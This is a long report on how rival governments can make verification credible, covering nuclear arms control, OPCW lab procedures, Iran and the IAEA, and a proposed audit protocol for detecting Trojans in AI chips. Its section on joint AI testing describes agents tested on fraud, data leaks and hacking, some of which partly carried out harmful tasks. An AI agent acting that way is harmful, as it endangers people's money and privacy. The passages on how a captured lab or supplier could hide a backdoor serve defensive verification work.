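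The targets were simple metal plates, and nobody has yet used this circuit to catch a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. Kowitt and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping. They have not worked out how to authenticate the neutron source, the detector or the cables, any of which could be a better place to cheat than the 500 parts on the board.

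Other researchers have removed electronics from the measurement itself. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The host secretly loads each detector with the negative of the image it expects, so a genuine object fills in the gaps and leaves a blank result. The inspector learns that two objects match without recording what they look like.

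### Can anyone prove that electronics are clean?

Some writers on AI verification repeat a conclusion from nuclear arms control that no accepted method can prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. The wording is hard to trace to a particular review, but the literature supports the claim. In a review presented in 2014, Yan and Glaser described fears of hidden trapdoors and leaks as serious obstacles to adopting information barriers, and called for a joint effort to build one that inspectors can authenticate. Ten years later, Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication "an open problem in arms control".

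Work since then has made the verdict less discouraging for small instruments. Examiners can check 500 large components against a circuit diagram, and random selection then gives a meaningful estimate of the remaining risk. A government only needs that risk to be low enough for the decision it has to make. The verdict still holds for modern digital chips. The vintage computer and the analog circuit are ways to avoid using such chips, and nobody has found a way to establish that the chips themselves can be trusted. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) notes that an attacker can alter hardware below the level of individual transistors, which a check against the circuit diagram would not reveal.

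The word "accepted" also makes the verdict partly political. Kowitt and colleagues point out that no state has yet tried to confirm warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another, so governments have never had to decide whether a barrier was good enough. Interest extends beyond the United States and Russia. In 2011 a Chinese weapons institute completed its own barrier, similar in function to the one the Americans had shown at Los Alamos.

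### From a radiation detector to an AI chip

An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models, is far more complex than any of these instruments. An H200 has about 80 billion transistors, nearly 19 million times as many as a 6502. Its designers cannot simplify it to make inspection easier, because customers buy it for its speed. An accelerator is normally the object being inspected, but one that reports its own location, as the Chip Security Act might require, is also a measuring instrument. Each government would then have to trust the accelerator as well as whatever device received its signals.

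The supply chain is also harder to deal with. Kowitt and colleagues chose transistors so common that either side could buy them from many sellers without attracting attention. Only Nvidia designs the H200, and a company ordering tens of thousands of them cannot hide who it is. A government could still buy a few anonymously and compare them with the ones in its data centres. This might reveal alterations made for a particular customer, but not a backdoor in the design that all the chips share.

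The number of units differs just as much. American engineers made fewer than 24 sets of radiation equipment for New START, according to Sandia Lab News, and Russian experts spent 30 days examining the new design before approving it. A large AI data centre may hold 100,000 chips or more. Examining 100,000 chips for the eight hours each that New START allowed would take one examiner 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of work.

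Random sampling uses up a smaller share of a larger stock. The 299-chip sample from the earlier example would use up only 0.3% of a stock of 100,000, whereas destroying one of 24 sets of treaty detectors uses up about 4%. But it is much more doubtful that examiners could recognise an alteration in an accelerator than in a circuit of 500 parts. This is one reason to leave the accelerators untrusted and watch them with separate, simpler devices, such as the narrow-purpose verification hardware that Harack and colleagues propose.

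## How do international inspectorates make laboratory results credible?

Even when both sides accept the instrument used on site, inspectors have to send some samples to a laboratory. Somebody has to choose the laboratory, check its work and persuade the losing side to believe the result. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the most developed procedure for this. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

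### How laboratories earn and lose designation

The OPCW sends real samples only to national laboratories that it has "designated". To be designated, a lab must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 and do well in the OPCW's own proficiency tests. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a lab needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. It normally has to take a test every calendar year to stay designated.

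Member states' labs help to run the tests. In the 58th test, which ended in March 2026, a South Korean military lab prepared the samples and a Spanish one reviewed the answers. The samples contained seven added chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas breaks down. A scientist at Porton Down, Britain's defence laboratory, says in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* that labs have 15 days to report their results after opening the samples.

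A lab that identified all seven chemicals and supported each with enough data got an A. A lab that missed one got a B, and a lab that found fewer than half got a D. Of the 25 graded labs, 12 got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D, according to the OPCW (2026). A Hungarian military lab correctly named every chemical but got a D because its data were not good enough to support any of them. By that standard, a chip lab that correctly located a Trojan but supplied unreadable images would fail.

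Labs that make mistakes must explain the cause in writing before they can enter the next test. The OPCW can suspend a designated lab that fails or remove it from the list, and either way the lab stops receiving real samples. In March 2026 the list had 29 labs in 24 countries, and four of the labs were suspended.

The OPCW has designated two labs each in China, Russia and the United States, and one in Iran. In its 58th test, all five Chinese, Russian and Iranian labs found all seven chemicals, as did the one American lab that took part. Rivals can evidently agree on a method and meet the same standard. But many of these labs belong to defence ministries, and a good grade is not evidence of honesty, as the case of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory shows. The OPCW protects against dishonest labs mostly through how it handles the samples.

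### From the inspected site to the laboratory

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected state's people normally take the sample, at the inspectors' request and in front of them. The inspectors analyse it on site if they can. In the procedure the OPCW describes, they split the sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one, and the inspectors use two on site and set aside five in case outside labs are needed. A state that disputes the result can test its own portion, though it would have to convince others that it had not altered that portion.

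If samples go to outside labs, the treaty requires at least two, and the OPCW's Director-General chooses them. The OPCW's own laboratory adds two decoys to each package, a control sample containing a known chemical and a blank containing only background material, such as soil or solvent. The outside lab does not know which vial is which. If it misses the chemical in the control, its failure to find anything in the real sample means little. If it reports a chemical in the blank, its equipment may be contaminated or it may be inventing results.

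The OPCW rehearsed the whole process in early 2003 (*Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise*, 2003). A lab in Singapore prepared a liquid to stand in for evidence. The team leader split it, sealed it and sent it to the Netherlands. Staff there checked the seals and weights, kept two vials in reserve and packed the other three with decoys. The packages then went to labs in Britain, South Africa and the United States, in containers with fibre-optic seals that would show tampering.

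All three labs identified the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank and found the same controlled chemical in the "evidence" sample. One lab found a second controlled chemical after concentrating the sample. Honest labs can therefore report different chemicals if one uses a more sensitive method, which is why the OPCW had set a minimum concentration for reporting. Chip labs would need a similar minimum size for reporting anomalies.

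The exercise also exposed practical weaknesses. Any airline or pilot could refuse to carry the samples, and the American package left three days late because an airport clearance had not arrived. The OPCW decided that its laboratory would need guards around the clock while it held real evidence. Nobody played a dishonest lab or tried to swap a vial, so the exercise tested logistics and competence more than resistance to cheating.

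The labs report to the Director-General. OPCW staff compile the results, and the treaty requires their report to describe the equipment and methods in detail. The inspected state can attach comments. But according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation does not publicly disclose which labs worked on a case. It also does not give member governments the labs' full reports. This secrecy makes it harder for a government to pressure a lab, but a suspicious member cannot tell whether the Director-General ever chooses labs from its own side. Having Russian and Chinese labs on the list may therefore do little to reassure either government about a particular case.

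The United States made an exception for itself when the Senate approved the treaty on the condition that no sample collected on American soil leave the country for analysis. The two designated American labs would meet the treaty's minimum, but one government could capture both, so their agreement would give a rival little extra assurance. Washington might well want a similar condition for its AI chips.

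### What the Salisbury samples settled

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, his daughter Yulia and a police officer were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury and taken to hospital. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified a nerve agent of the Novichok type, which Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain then asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify the chemical independently.

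The OPCW's team took its own samples from the victims' blood and from contaminated places. It also obtained portions of the samples that British officials had collected, to check Britain's analysis. Four designated labs analysed the samples. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), published on 12 April, confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted that it was very pure. The summary did not name a culprit, and the chemical's name and structure appeared only in a classified report for member states.

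Two days later Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that Moscow had obtained confidential information from one of the designated labs, in Spiez, Switzerland. He said the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and one of its precursors. He added that NATO countries had held BZ and that Russia had never developed it, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. If the labs had found BZ in the Salisbury samples, the OPCW had left out a result that pointed away from Russia.

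On 18 April the OPCW explained that the precursor, known as 3Q, was in the control sample its own laboratory had prepared and "has nothing to do with the samples collected" in Salisbury (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2018). Two labs had correctly reported the precursor and had found no chemical other than the nerve agent in the real samples. The Spiez laboratory could not defend itself. Its spokesman told Russian media that its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything (Arms Control Law, *Novichok between opinion and fact*, 2018).

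The OPCW's explanation is much more plausible than Lavrov's. The 2003 exercise used the same kind of control fifteen years earlier, so the OPCW did not invent the practice to get out of trouble. But Lavrov spoke of BZ itself and the OPCW only of its precursor, and only the labs' full reports could resolve that discrepancy. The OPCW withheld those reports from members to protect the labs' identities, so a government that distrusted the OPCW had only the OPCW's word for what had been in each vial. The OPCW could have given members a sealed record of the control's contents before the results came in, and opened it when the dispute began.

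The case also shows how a control can fail against a dishonest lab. It was public knowledge that the Salisbury samples were supposed to contain a nerve agent, so a captured lab could have passed the test by reporting the 3Q in the control while leaving out the nerve agent. If the control had contained the same nerve agent as the evidence, the lab would have had two positive vials and no way to tell them apart. Had it left one out of its report, it would have had a 50% chance of omitting the control and being caught. Two captured labs guessing independently would both have escaped only a quarter of the time. For chips, a planted Trojan should therefore resemble the one the relying party fears.

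Russia wanted a part in the investigation, and most of its objections were not about chemistry. On 4 April the OPCW's Executive Council rejected its proposal for a joint investigation by 15 votes to six, with 17 abstentions. The treaty gives the right to keep part of a sample to the state where inspectors take it, which was Britain, so Russia had nothing to test. In November 2019 the OPCW's members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals, but Russia continued to deny responsibility for the attack.

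More than 20 countries had expelled Russian diplomats in late March, before the labs reported, so Britain's allies hardly needed the finding. The OPCW's work probably mattered more to governments that had not taken sides, although evidence that it changed their policies is hard to find.

There was good reason for the secrecy around the labs. In October 2018 the Dutch government revealed that on 13 April, the day before Lavrov spoke, it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment outside the OPCW's headquarters. They had planned to go on to Switzerland, where the Spiez laboratory was a target. Such operations are easier when an inspectorate publishes the names of its labs, but if it keeps everything secret, it has little evidence to show members when someone leaks a partial account.

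### Who measures and who judges

Nuclear inspectorates have divided the work in other ways, and differ most in whether an international body, a neighbouring country or each member government draws the conclusion.

| Arrangement | Who collects the evidence | Who draws the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA and Euratom | Inspectors from both bodies, sharing some tasks and equipment | Each body separately |
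| ABACC | Argentine inspectors in Brazil and Brazilian inspectors in Argentina, alongside the IAEA | ABACC and the IAEA, separately |
| Nuclear test ban | Monitoring stations, mostly run by their host countries | Each member government |

The IAEA has laboratories near Vienna and a network of about two dozen others in member states. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cotton cloths, because a few microscopic particles can show how far somebody has enriched uranium. Staff in Austria replace the name of the site with a code before sending samples to the other labs. They also check the labs' work by sending them samples of known composition. The agency then compares the results with the state's declarations and other evidence, and draws its own conclusion.

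In the European Union, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares inspections with Euratom, the nuclear community whose inspectors work for the European Commission. During negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that leaving the job to Euratom would amount to Western European countries inspecting themselves. Under a 1973 agreement, the IAEA takes account of Euratom's findings but makes its own measurements and observations. Since 1992 the two have shared equipment and divided tasks to avoid duplicate work, but they still reach separate conclusions.

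This saves effort, and outsiders don't have to rely on Euratom alone. How useful it is to a suspicious government depends on how much the IAEA still measures for itself. A Chinese ministry might similarly accept an American lab's measurements on most chips if Chinese experts could repeat a random sample of them.

Brazil and Argentina give each government's experts a more direct role. Both had secret enrichment programmes in the 1980s, and each worried about the other's. In 1991 they created ABACC, a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. The inspectors come from their national nuclear authorities but answer to ABACC during a mission. Each country therefore learns about the other from its own nationals, without needing an auditor from a third country.

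However, ABACC is weak evidence that mutual inspection can create trust between enemies. The presidents of Argentina and Brazil had already toured each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, both countries had returned to civilian rule, and neither had a bomb. Two friendly neighbours might also agree to overlook each other's violations, so third countries want the IAEA to inspect as well, which it does under a four-party agreement.

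ABACC has not removed the conflict between inspection and trade secrets either. In 2004 Brazil kept the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. The two sides agreed that inspectors could see part of the equipment around the centrifuges. A chip designer would probably want to hide much of a chip's layout in a similar way, but the hidden part could contain a backdoor.

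The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty makes each government responsible for judging whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The treaty has not entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it already runs more than 300 stations, which monitor for shock waves and sample the air for radioactive material. The organisation sends its members the raw data as well as its own analysis.

The monitoring stations digitally sign their data, so a recipient can detect later changes. Rivals can accept the measurements and still dispute what they mean, as with the OECD's chemical safety data. Governments with good seismologists benefit most, since a small country may have nobody to analyse the records and have to rely on the organisation's bulletins or an ally's opinion.

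A signature cannot ensure that a station sends its data. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test range, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped transmitting for a time. A Russian official said sending the data was voluntary. Other members could not prove what the stations would have recorded, but they all knew the data were missing.

### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

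The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) gave Iraq good reason to distrust inspectors. The Security Council created it in 1991 to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Because UNSCOM had few staff of its own, governments lent it experts and supplied intelligence and equipment. Many of the experts stayed on their governments' payrolls.

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Some of the eavesdropping had begun as a way to help the inspectors find hidden weapons. According to *The Washington Post*, American agencies had also put their own equipment into UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling UNSCOM. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, partly to excuse its own obstruction. It was right about the spying, but it had also hidden weapons programmes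 from the inspectors.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. The targets included the security organisations that guarded Saddam Hussein, which UNSCOM had investigated because they helped hide weapons. An Iraqi official could reasonably conclude that admitting inspectors had made the country easier to attack.

UNSCOM's laboratory evidence was also in dispute by then. In June 1998, UNSCOM reported that an American army lab had found traces of VX, a nerve agent, on fragments of Iraqi missile warheads. Iraq denied ever having put VX in weapons. Labs in France and Switzerland then helped test further fragments. The Swiss lab did not find VX, and the French results were ambiguous. These results did not refute the American one, because the labs had not tested the same pieces of metal. Chip labs could have the same problem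 if their tests destroy the chips, because each lab would then be testing different chips from the batch.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that information should not flow back to them. UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States and Britain invaded. American investigators later found none either. UNMOVIC was more independent than UNSCOM, but its findings did not persuade the US government, which trusted its own intelligence more.

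### Iran and the IAEA

Iran now says much the same about the IAEA as Iraq said about UNSCOM. In 2023, two years before the present dispute, Israeli officials made the opposite complaint, accusing the agency of capitulating to Iran after it closed two lines of inquiry. Rafael Grossi, its Director General, replied that the agency was "neutral", "impartial" and "technical" (Al-Monitor, 2023). Criticism from both sides is evidence against constant bias, but it does not prove that an inspectorate is neutral, since the inspectorate might have been wrong both times.

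On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries, found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, accused Grossi of writing an "absolutely biased report" that became a pretext for war, Dawn reported. Grossi called the idea that the report had enabled the attack "absolutely absurd", according to The National (2025).

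*Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, from the British defence institute RUSI, supports the agency on the substance. According to the paper, the agency's report largely restated old questions that Iran had repeatedly failed to answer credibly, about its past activities and its accounts of nuclear material. But an accurate report can still be useful to an attacker. Grossi's reply addressed the report's purpose, not Iran's complaint about how other governments used it.

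Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation, which passed with 221 of 223 votes, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. The agency withdrew its last inspectors. In September 2025 the two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but Iran kept the bombed ones closed. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2025), argued that the damaged sites were unsafe, that the attackers were still threatening to return, and that nobody had ever needed to apply inspection rules in such conditions.

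War broke out again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped all its fieldwork in Iran that month. Fieldwork resumed in about the first week of June with a routine visit to the Bushehr nuclear power station. By then the agency had lost continuity of knowledge, its unbroken record of where nuclear material is (IAEA, 2026). The material it lost track of includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors last verified in June 2025. This is like a break in the chain of custody, and even full access might not repair it, because inspectors would have to reconstruct what happened to the uranium while they were away.

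Iran's accusations have become more personal. In June 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that Grossi was "entirely at the disposal of the United States and the West" and had never condemned the attacks, according to Dawn. That month Grossi told the board that an attack on any nuclear facility was unacceptable and that the agency had "no double or triple standards" on nuclear safety. This answers part of the charge, though he did not say who was to blame. In November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Nobody has publicly documented him doing so the way reporters documented the spying through UNSCOM.

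On 13 November 2026 the agency suggested that Iran restore access in "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran declined even to discuss resuming inspections for now, citing the security situation (APA, *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab*, 2026). Six days later Grossi told the board that Bushehr was the only site the agency had inspected in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspectors returning. Najafi replied that this blamed the victim for the aggressor's acts (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

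More accurate laboratories could do little to resolve this dispute. Iran fears what inspectors might reveal to governments that have bombed it. Those governments fear that Iran may be concealing uranium, and without access the IAEA cannot tell them whether it is doing that or protecting itself. According to the Stimson Center, an American research institute, Iran wants any future agreement to change how the agency is governed. The European Union reaffirmed its "full support" for the agency's impartial work in September (European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026)), but this is unlikely to have changed Iran's position.

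AI data centres could raise the same fear. An inspector who checks chips also learns where they are, how the building gets its power and what protects it. A government that expected sabotage might refuse the visit even if it had no banned chips.

### Results that opponents accepted

The IAEA's laboratory work has helped Iran. In 2003 inspectors' swipe samples from Iranian sites contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that Iran might have enriched uranium close to weapons grade. Iran said the particles came from second-hand centrifuge parts it had got from abroad. In 2005 Pakistan, where the parts had come from, gave the agency some components for comparison. The agency concluded that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles.

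This removed one of Washington's main pieces of evidence. According to press reports at the time, scientists from the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Japan had examined the data together. American officials did not have to take the IAEA's word for it, because their own experts had seen the measurements. They still suspected Iran for other reasons.

Chemical evidence from Syria also partly persuaded a hostile government. After rockets killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, UN inspectors sent samples to designated labs in four European countries, which found sarin, a nerve agent. Russia, Syria's ally, accepted that somebody had used chemical weapons but blamed the rebels. The inspectors had no mandate to say who was responsible, but a later joint body of the OPCW and the UN did. In October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for another sarin attack.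 Russia rejected that conclusion and vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate the following month.

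## What would a shared protocol for testing AI hardware contain?

The OPCW's laboratories can compare results because they have practised on the same samples under the same written rules. No international body appears to have organised such practice for AI chips. The nearest equivalent is a series of exercises in which government institutes test the same AI models and compare their answers. These exercises don't cover how to find a hidden circuit in a chip, because models are software, but they show how competent institutes on friendly terms can get different answers to the same question.

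### Do different institutes get the same answer?

The institutes belong to a network founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its subject as AI measurement and evaluation, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

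Shortly before the network's first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores each institute obtained.

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, % correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
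| Reading comprehension, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 percentage points apart. They shared code and read transcripts together, and traced the gap to their software, which picked out the final answer from the model's text differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning.

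The reading scores differed because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The American test therefore came closer to measuring the best the model could do, while the other two came closer to measuring what it did with little help. Both are reasonable to measure, but a government that saw only the scores might think one team had made a mistake.

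Correcting the maths score together was sensible for friendly institutes. Between rivals, agreement reached this way would be weaker evidence, because a relying party could not easily tell whether a lab had fixed a bug or changed its result to match the others. As a possible safeguard, Singapore AISI mentions having teams register their methods before they start.

A second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are AI models that plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. The network published the results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Every member except the United States took part.

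Half of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's institute ran the tests in nine languages, and staff from the participating institutes marked records of the agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Two other AI models marked the same records. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one model disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%.

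Many of the disagreements were about definitions. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human markers failed it for partly complying, but some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task. The human markers also disagreed among themselves, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Chip analysts would face similar questions, such as whether an extra circuit that connects to nothing counts as a Trojan.

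In the other half of the exercise, the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two models, E and F, on hacking puzzles. They began with a common set-up, and then each institute varied different settings. The choice of puzzle collection affected the success rate more than any of these settings did. A keyword search found signs of faults in the tests, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

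The report on the exercise mixes up two models in its list of key findings. Its detailed analysis shows that Model E did worse when testers raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, while Model F was hardly affected. The official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, contains the same error, so a government that received only the summary would attribute the drop in performance to the wrong model.

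Seah and colleagues warn against reading too much into small differences in the fraud and leaks results. Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, in a single run, so a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks. The institutes also mostly divided the tests among themselves instead of repeating one another's. The 2024 pilot is therefore better evidence of whether separate institutes get the same answer.

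UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight principles that the network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat them. They should choose settings that suit the purpose, check their results for faults and report each evaluation separately. They should also make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, include estimates of uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

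The members left five questions open: whether a test should start from a theory of how harm would happen, what to prioritise when resources are short, how much information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as models. Some members have since offered answers. Canada's institute, for example, favours openness about methods but would withhold details that could help someone cause harm, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

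In July 2026 the network followed the principles with detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers only automated tests of AI models and leaves out how to interpret the results, which rival governments would probably argue about most. The principles would also suit a chip audit, but they are too general for a lab to use as instructions.

### Comparing laboratories with a z-score

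When labs report numbers, an organiser can put their errors on a common scale. For trials in which many labs measure the same material, Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, recommend the z-score:

z = (x − a) / s

Here *x* is the lab's result and *a* is the assigned value, the organiser's best estimate of the truth. The organiser sets *s*, a standard deviation, according to how accurate the results need to be for their purpose. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score below −3 or above 3 means the lab should find out what went wrong. Scores in between are questionable, but even a good lab would get one about once in 20 tests.

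The pilot's maths scores can serve as an example, although the institutes did not calculate z-scores. Suppose the assigned value was 96% and *s* was 1 percentage point. Singapore's first result would then have scored:

z = (89.9 − 96) / 1 = −6.1

This is far outside the acceptable range, and there was a fault. The corrected result would have scored 0.2, the British one −1.2 and the American one 0.4.

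For a chip, the governments would have to agree on *s* before testing, because it determines which errors they will tolerate. AMD's MI325X, for example, is only about 100 below the US export limit of 21,000 for processing performance. If *s* were 1% of the limit, or 210, a lab could measure the chip at 21,000 and get a z-score of about 0.5, which is satisfactory, even though the error would change whether the sale was legal.

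The assigned value can cause disputes too. Thompson and colleagues let organisers derive it from the participants' own results, but if most of the labs came from one alliance, that alliance would in effect decide what counted as correct. Making a test item with known properties would be safer.

A z-score also requires a numerical result, so it could help compare labs' measurements of speed or power consumption, but not their reports on whether a chip contains a Trojan. For those reports, the organiser can count how many deliberately altered chips each lab detects.

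### Nine steps

The quantities, prices and error rates in this hypothetical example are assumptions. A company in one country sells a batch of 10,000 AI chips to a buyer in a rival country. The buyer's government fears that someone added circuits during manufacture. Three labs examine a sample of the chips, one chosen by each government and one in a third country that both accept.

| Step | In the example | Precedent |
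|---|---|---|
| Agree the claim and pass mark | One security module matches its layout | Chemical weapons tests |
| Register the batch | A list of 10,000 serial numbers, fixed before the draw | Only proposed for chips |
| Draw the sample by a joint coin flip | 300 chips to test and 1,000 to keep | Random selection in arms control exercises; the coin flip is only proposed |
| Seal the sample and divide it | 100 chips for each lab | Chemical weapons tests |
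| Mix in altered chips | 30 for each lab | Chemical controls; for chips, only trials with altered layouts |
| Commit to results, then reveal them | All three labs reveal on the same day | Fixed deadlines in proficiency tests; cryptographic commitments are only proposed |
| Release images and raw data | Both governments' analysts view them in a guarded room | Data sharing under the nuclear test ban; only proposed for secret chip designs |
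| Send disagreements to a referee | A fourth lab, agreed in advance | Appeal panels in trade inspection; only proposed for chips |
| Keep untested chips | 1,000 chips under both governments' seals | Reserve portions in chemical weapons tests |

Governments or inspectorates have used some form of most of these steps, but nobody seems to have combined them in a chip audit. The closest sketch is *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, which proposes registering a batch of chips, drawing some at random, adding altered ones and publishing the results.

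### Fixing the claim and drawing the sample

The two governments first write down the claim to be tested, which is that in every chip in the batch, the lowest layer of the security module matches the layout the designer has filed with both governments. The module covers one square millimetre. A lab must report any added or replaced logic cell, and the batch passes if nobody confirms a mismatch in the sample. This test would not detect a backdoor that the designer drew into the layout, or a change elsewhere on the chip.

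A narrow claim is affordable to check, but a cheat who knows its limits can hide a Trojan outside them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification method and keeping others secret. The governments could apply this by randomly choosing a second square millimetre to inspect after the factory has finished the chips. But that square would be only about 1/800 of the area of the largest AI chips, so a small Trojan would probably go undetected.

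The supplier then registers the serial numbers, and both governments seal the warehouse. Registration has to come before the draw, or the supplier could remove altered chips after learning which ones the labs would examine. Publishing the full list might reveal more about sales than the supplier wants. The supplier could instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the list, a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them, and show the list only to the inspectors.

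The workshop's participants rejected the simpler option of letting the buyer purchase extra chips and test those, because the manufacturer and the buyer might collude and because the owner of the chips may have to convince other parties too. They also proposed assigning the untested chips to buyers at random, so that a manufacturer could not send altered ones to a particular customer.

To draw the sample, each government secretly picks a number and publishes a commitment to it. Once both commitments are public, the governments reveal their numbers and add them. Suppose the chips are numbered from 0 to 9,999 and the governments pick 7,214 and 5,903. The sum is 13,117, and dropping the first digit selects chip 3,117. Neither government can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. In practice, they would use much longer numbers and feed the sum into a published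 program that selects all 1,300 chips.

The government that reveals second knows the outcome before the other does, and could refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes it. The agreement would have to count a refusal as a failed audit. The workshop's alternative was a public source of random numbers that anyone can check, which would avoid this problem if both governments trusted the source.

### Dividing the chips

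By the sampling formula used earlier, a sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including an altered one if 1% of the batch is altered. The government can rely on all 300 only if all three labs are honest. If one lab hides what it finds, the sample shrinks to 200 chips and the chance falls to 87%. If the government trusts only its own lab, the sample is 100 chips and the chance is 63%.

For each government to reach 95% confidence from its own lab alone, every lab would need about 300 chips. The labs would destroy 900 chips in total, or 9% of the batch. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would cost $27 million, compared with $9 million for 300 chips shared among the labs. The governments would have to decide whether to pay for one audit shared by three labs or three separate audits.

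Time is also a constraint. The German trial with 40 hidden changes took about 36 hours per square millimetre. At that pace, a lab with five microscopes would need 39 days to examine its 100 sampled chips and 30 altered ones, or 99 days if it sampled 300. Modern AI chips are denser than those in the trial, so both figures are probably too low.

### Altering chips on purpose

The altered chips test whether the labs would notice a Trojan, but they are hard to make. The factory would have to produce them separately with modified masks (the stencils used to print the circuits), which are expensive for an advanced chip. The workshop's participants also pointed out that the manufacturer would have to cooperate, which could create new opportunities for attack. A manufacturer that had hidden a real Trojan could tell a captured lab which chips had been altered for the test.

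Existing work covers only part of a shared protocol. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which some teams inserted Trojans into chip layouts and others tried to make the layouts resistant. An audit could cheaply copy the German red team's method by giving each lab a layout with secret changes and requiring it to report every mismatch. Like other planted tests, this would measure a lab's skill better than its honesty.

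The governments also have to decide who picks the altered chips. If the buyer's government picked them for its own lab, it could give the lab the list. Each government should choose the altered chips for the other's lab, from a catalogue of changes agreed in advance, and share the choice for the third lab. Each would publish a commitment to its list before testing began. Otherwise, a supplier could explain away a real Trojan by claiming afterwards that it had altered that chip for the test.

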